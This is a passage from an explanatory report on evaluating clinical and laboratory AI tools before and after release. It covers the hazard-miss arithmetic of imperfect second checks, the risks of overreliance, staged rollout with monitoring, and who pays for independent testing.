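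A use counts as failure-free only if someone would have noticed a failure. OpenEvidence receives 307,200 questions in less than eight hours, but that volume is evidence of safety only if someone checks the answers. Monitoring must also include cases in which the tool raised no concern, such as visits where AI Consult showed only green ticks.

Strictly speaking, a new model sets $n$ back to zero, but the hospital can reuse its old cases. Suppose experts have graded 3,000 answers from the old version, and the new version makes the same recommendation in 90% of the cases. The experts then need to read only the 300 answers that differ, which takes 50 hours instead of 500. The developers must not tune the system on those cases, and the hospital still has to check whether staff respond differently to the new version.

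### The case for an imperfect second check

People also make mistakes while they wait for a tool. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, criticises researchers who called AI models unsafe for laboratory work because none had identified more than 70% of the hazards in their benchmark. Radpour would rather ask how much safer a person becomes with the tool. An AI model may make different mistakes from a person, because it doesn't get tired or stop noticing familiar dangers as people do.

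Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hazards. A person working alone misses 20% of them, or 200, and the tool misses 30%. If the misses are independent and the person acts on every correct warning, a hazard goes unnoticed only when both miss it:

$$0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.06.$$

That leaves 60 missed hazards instead of 200. Radpour also gives the example of a tired person on a night shift who misses half of all hazards. The same tool would reduce the share missed to 15%.

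This is a sound argument about what is possible, but Radpour presents no new measurements, and independence is a generous assumption. A more general formula is

$$\text{share missed} = t\,r + (1-t)\,i,$$

where $t$ is the share of hazards the tool misses, $r$ is the share of those that the person misses as well, and $i$ is the share of correctly flagged hazards that the person still fails to deal with. Keeping $t$ at 30% gives these results:

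| What the person does | $r$ | $i$ | Hazards missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the tool | – | – | 200 |
| Checks independently and acts on every warning | 20% | 0% | 60 |
| Checks independently but fails to deal with a few flagged hazards | 20% | 5% | 95 |
| Finds the same hazards difficult as the tool does | 50% | 0% | 150 |
| Relies on the tool and seldom looks for other hazards | 80% | 0% | 240 |

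The tool's accuracy is unchanged in the last row, but the laboratory is less safe than it was without the tool. If the person acts on every warning, the tool does more harm than good once $r$ exceeds two-thirds. Radpour recognises this danger and calls for benchmarks that measure how people respond.

Studies of people using such tools have found different effects. Physicians in the Chinese stroke study did much better with advice, while health workers in Kano hardly improved. Each tool therefore needs its own measurement of $r$, which a test with planted errors could provide in weeks rather than years.

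Radpour also regards false alarms as a nuisance and missed hazards as the real danger. That is reasonable for a tool that only points out hazards, but not for one that recommends treatment, because a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient who should not have had it.

### The case for waiting

The main argument for waiting is that a tool with unknown failures can cause harm that nobody counts. If a sepsis alarm stays silent and the doctor feels reassured, the patient's record will show a late diagnosis but not the reason for it. Human errors often go uncounted too, but one tool can repeat the same error in hundreds of hospitals.

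AI Consult shows how difficult the choice can be even after a trial. By the trial's best estimate, waiting a year would mean about 2,000 more treatment failures among Penda's 400,000 annual visits, with a plausible range from 400 fewer to 5,200 more. Most of these failures are not serious, but the trial could not rule out that the tool contributes to about 250 serious events a year.

On those figures, Penda has a better case for continuing to use its tool under close monitoring than for stopping until someone runs a trial of 139,000 people. The case for continuing is much weaker for a tool that has had no trial, because the size of its benefit is also unknown. It is also weaker where a patient would otherwise see a specialist.

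Delaying a tool's release helps only if somebody uses the time to test it. Otherwise, patients lose any benefit and nobody learns whether the tool works. Releasing it to everyone at once also makes this hard to learn, because no comparison group remains. Releasing it to randomly chosen staff avoids both problems, provided it has first done well in silent running, where staff don't see its output, and in tests with planted errors.

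### Who pays and who gains

The maker gains most directly from early release, through sales, advertising or a lead over its competitors. Hospitals may save staff time. Patients receive both the benefit and the harm, usually without a say in the matter. Patients with no specialist nearby may have the most to gain, but their clinics are the least able to tell whether the advice is wrong.

Testing a system costs far more than building it. AI agents built working RAG systems for less than $20 each in model charges. Testing against a limit of one failure in 1,000 would take 500 hours of expert reading, or $50,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of writing reference answers and studying patients.

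No single organisation has a strong reason to pay for assessment. A maker that publishes a bad result helps its competitors. A hospital that pays for a good test gives every other hospital the results for free, and the next model may make them obsolete. Outside funders have filled some of the gap, as the Gates Foundation did for the Kenyan patient trial. Companies have also funded research on their own products, as OpenAI did with the quality-improvement study in Kenya. This gets the work done but gives the company an interest in what the researchers measure and publish.

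Hospitals could share the cost by buying together and requiring the maker to pay for an independent test of each major version. If 100 hospitals split the $50,000, each would pay $500. Each would still have to pay for local checks, such as testing whether the night staff on its children's ward notice a wrong dose.
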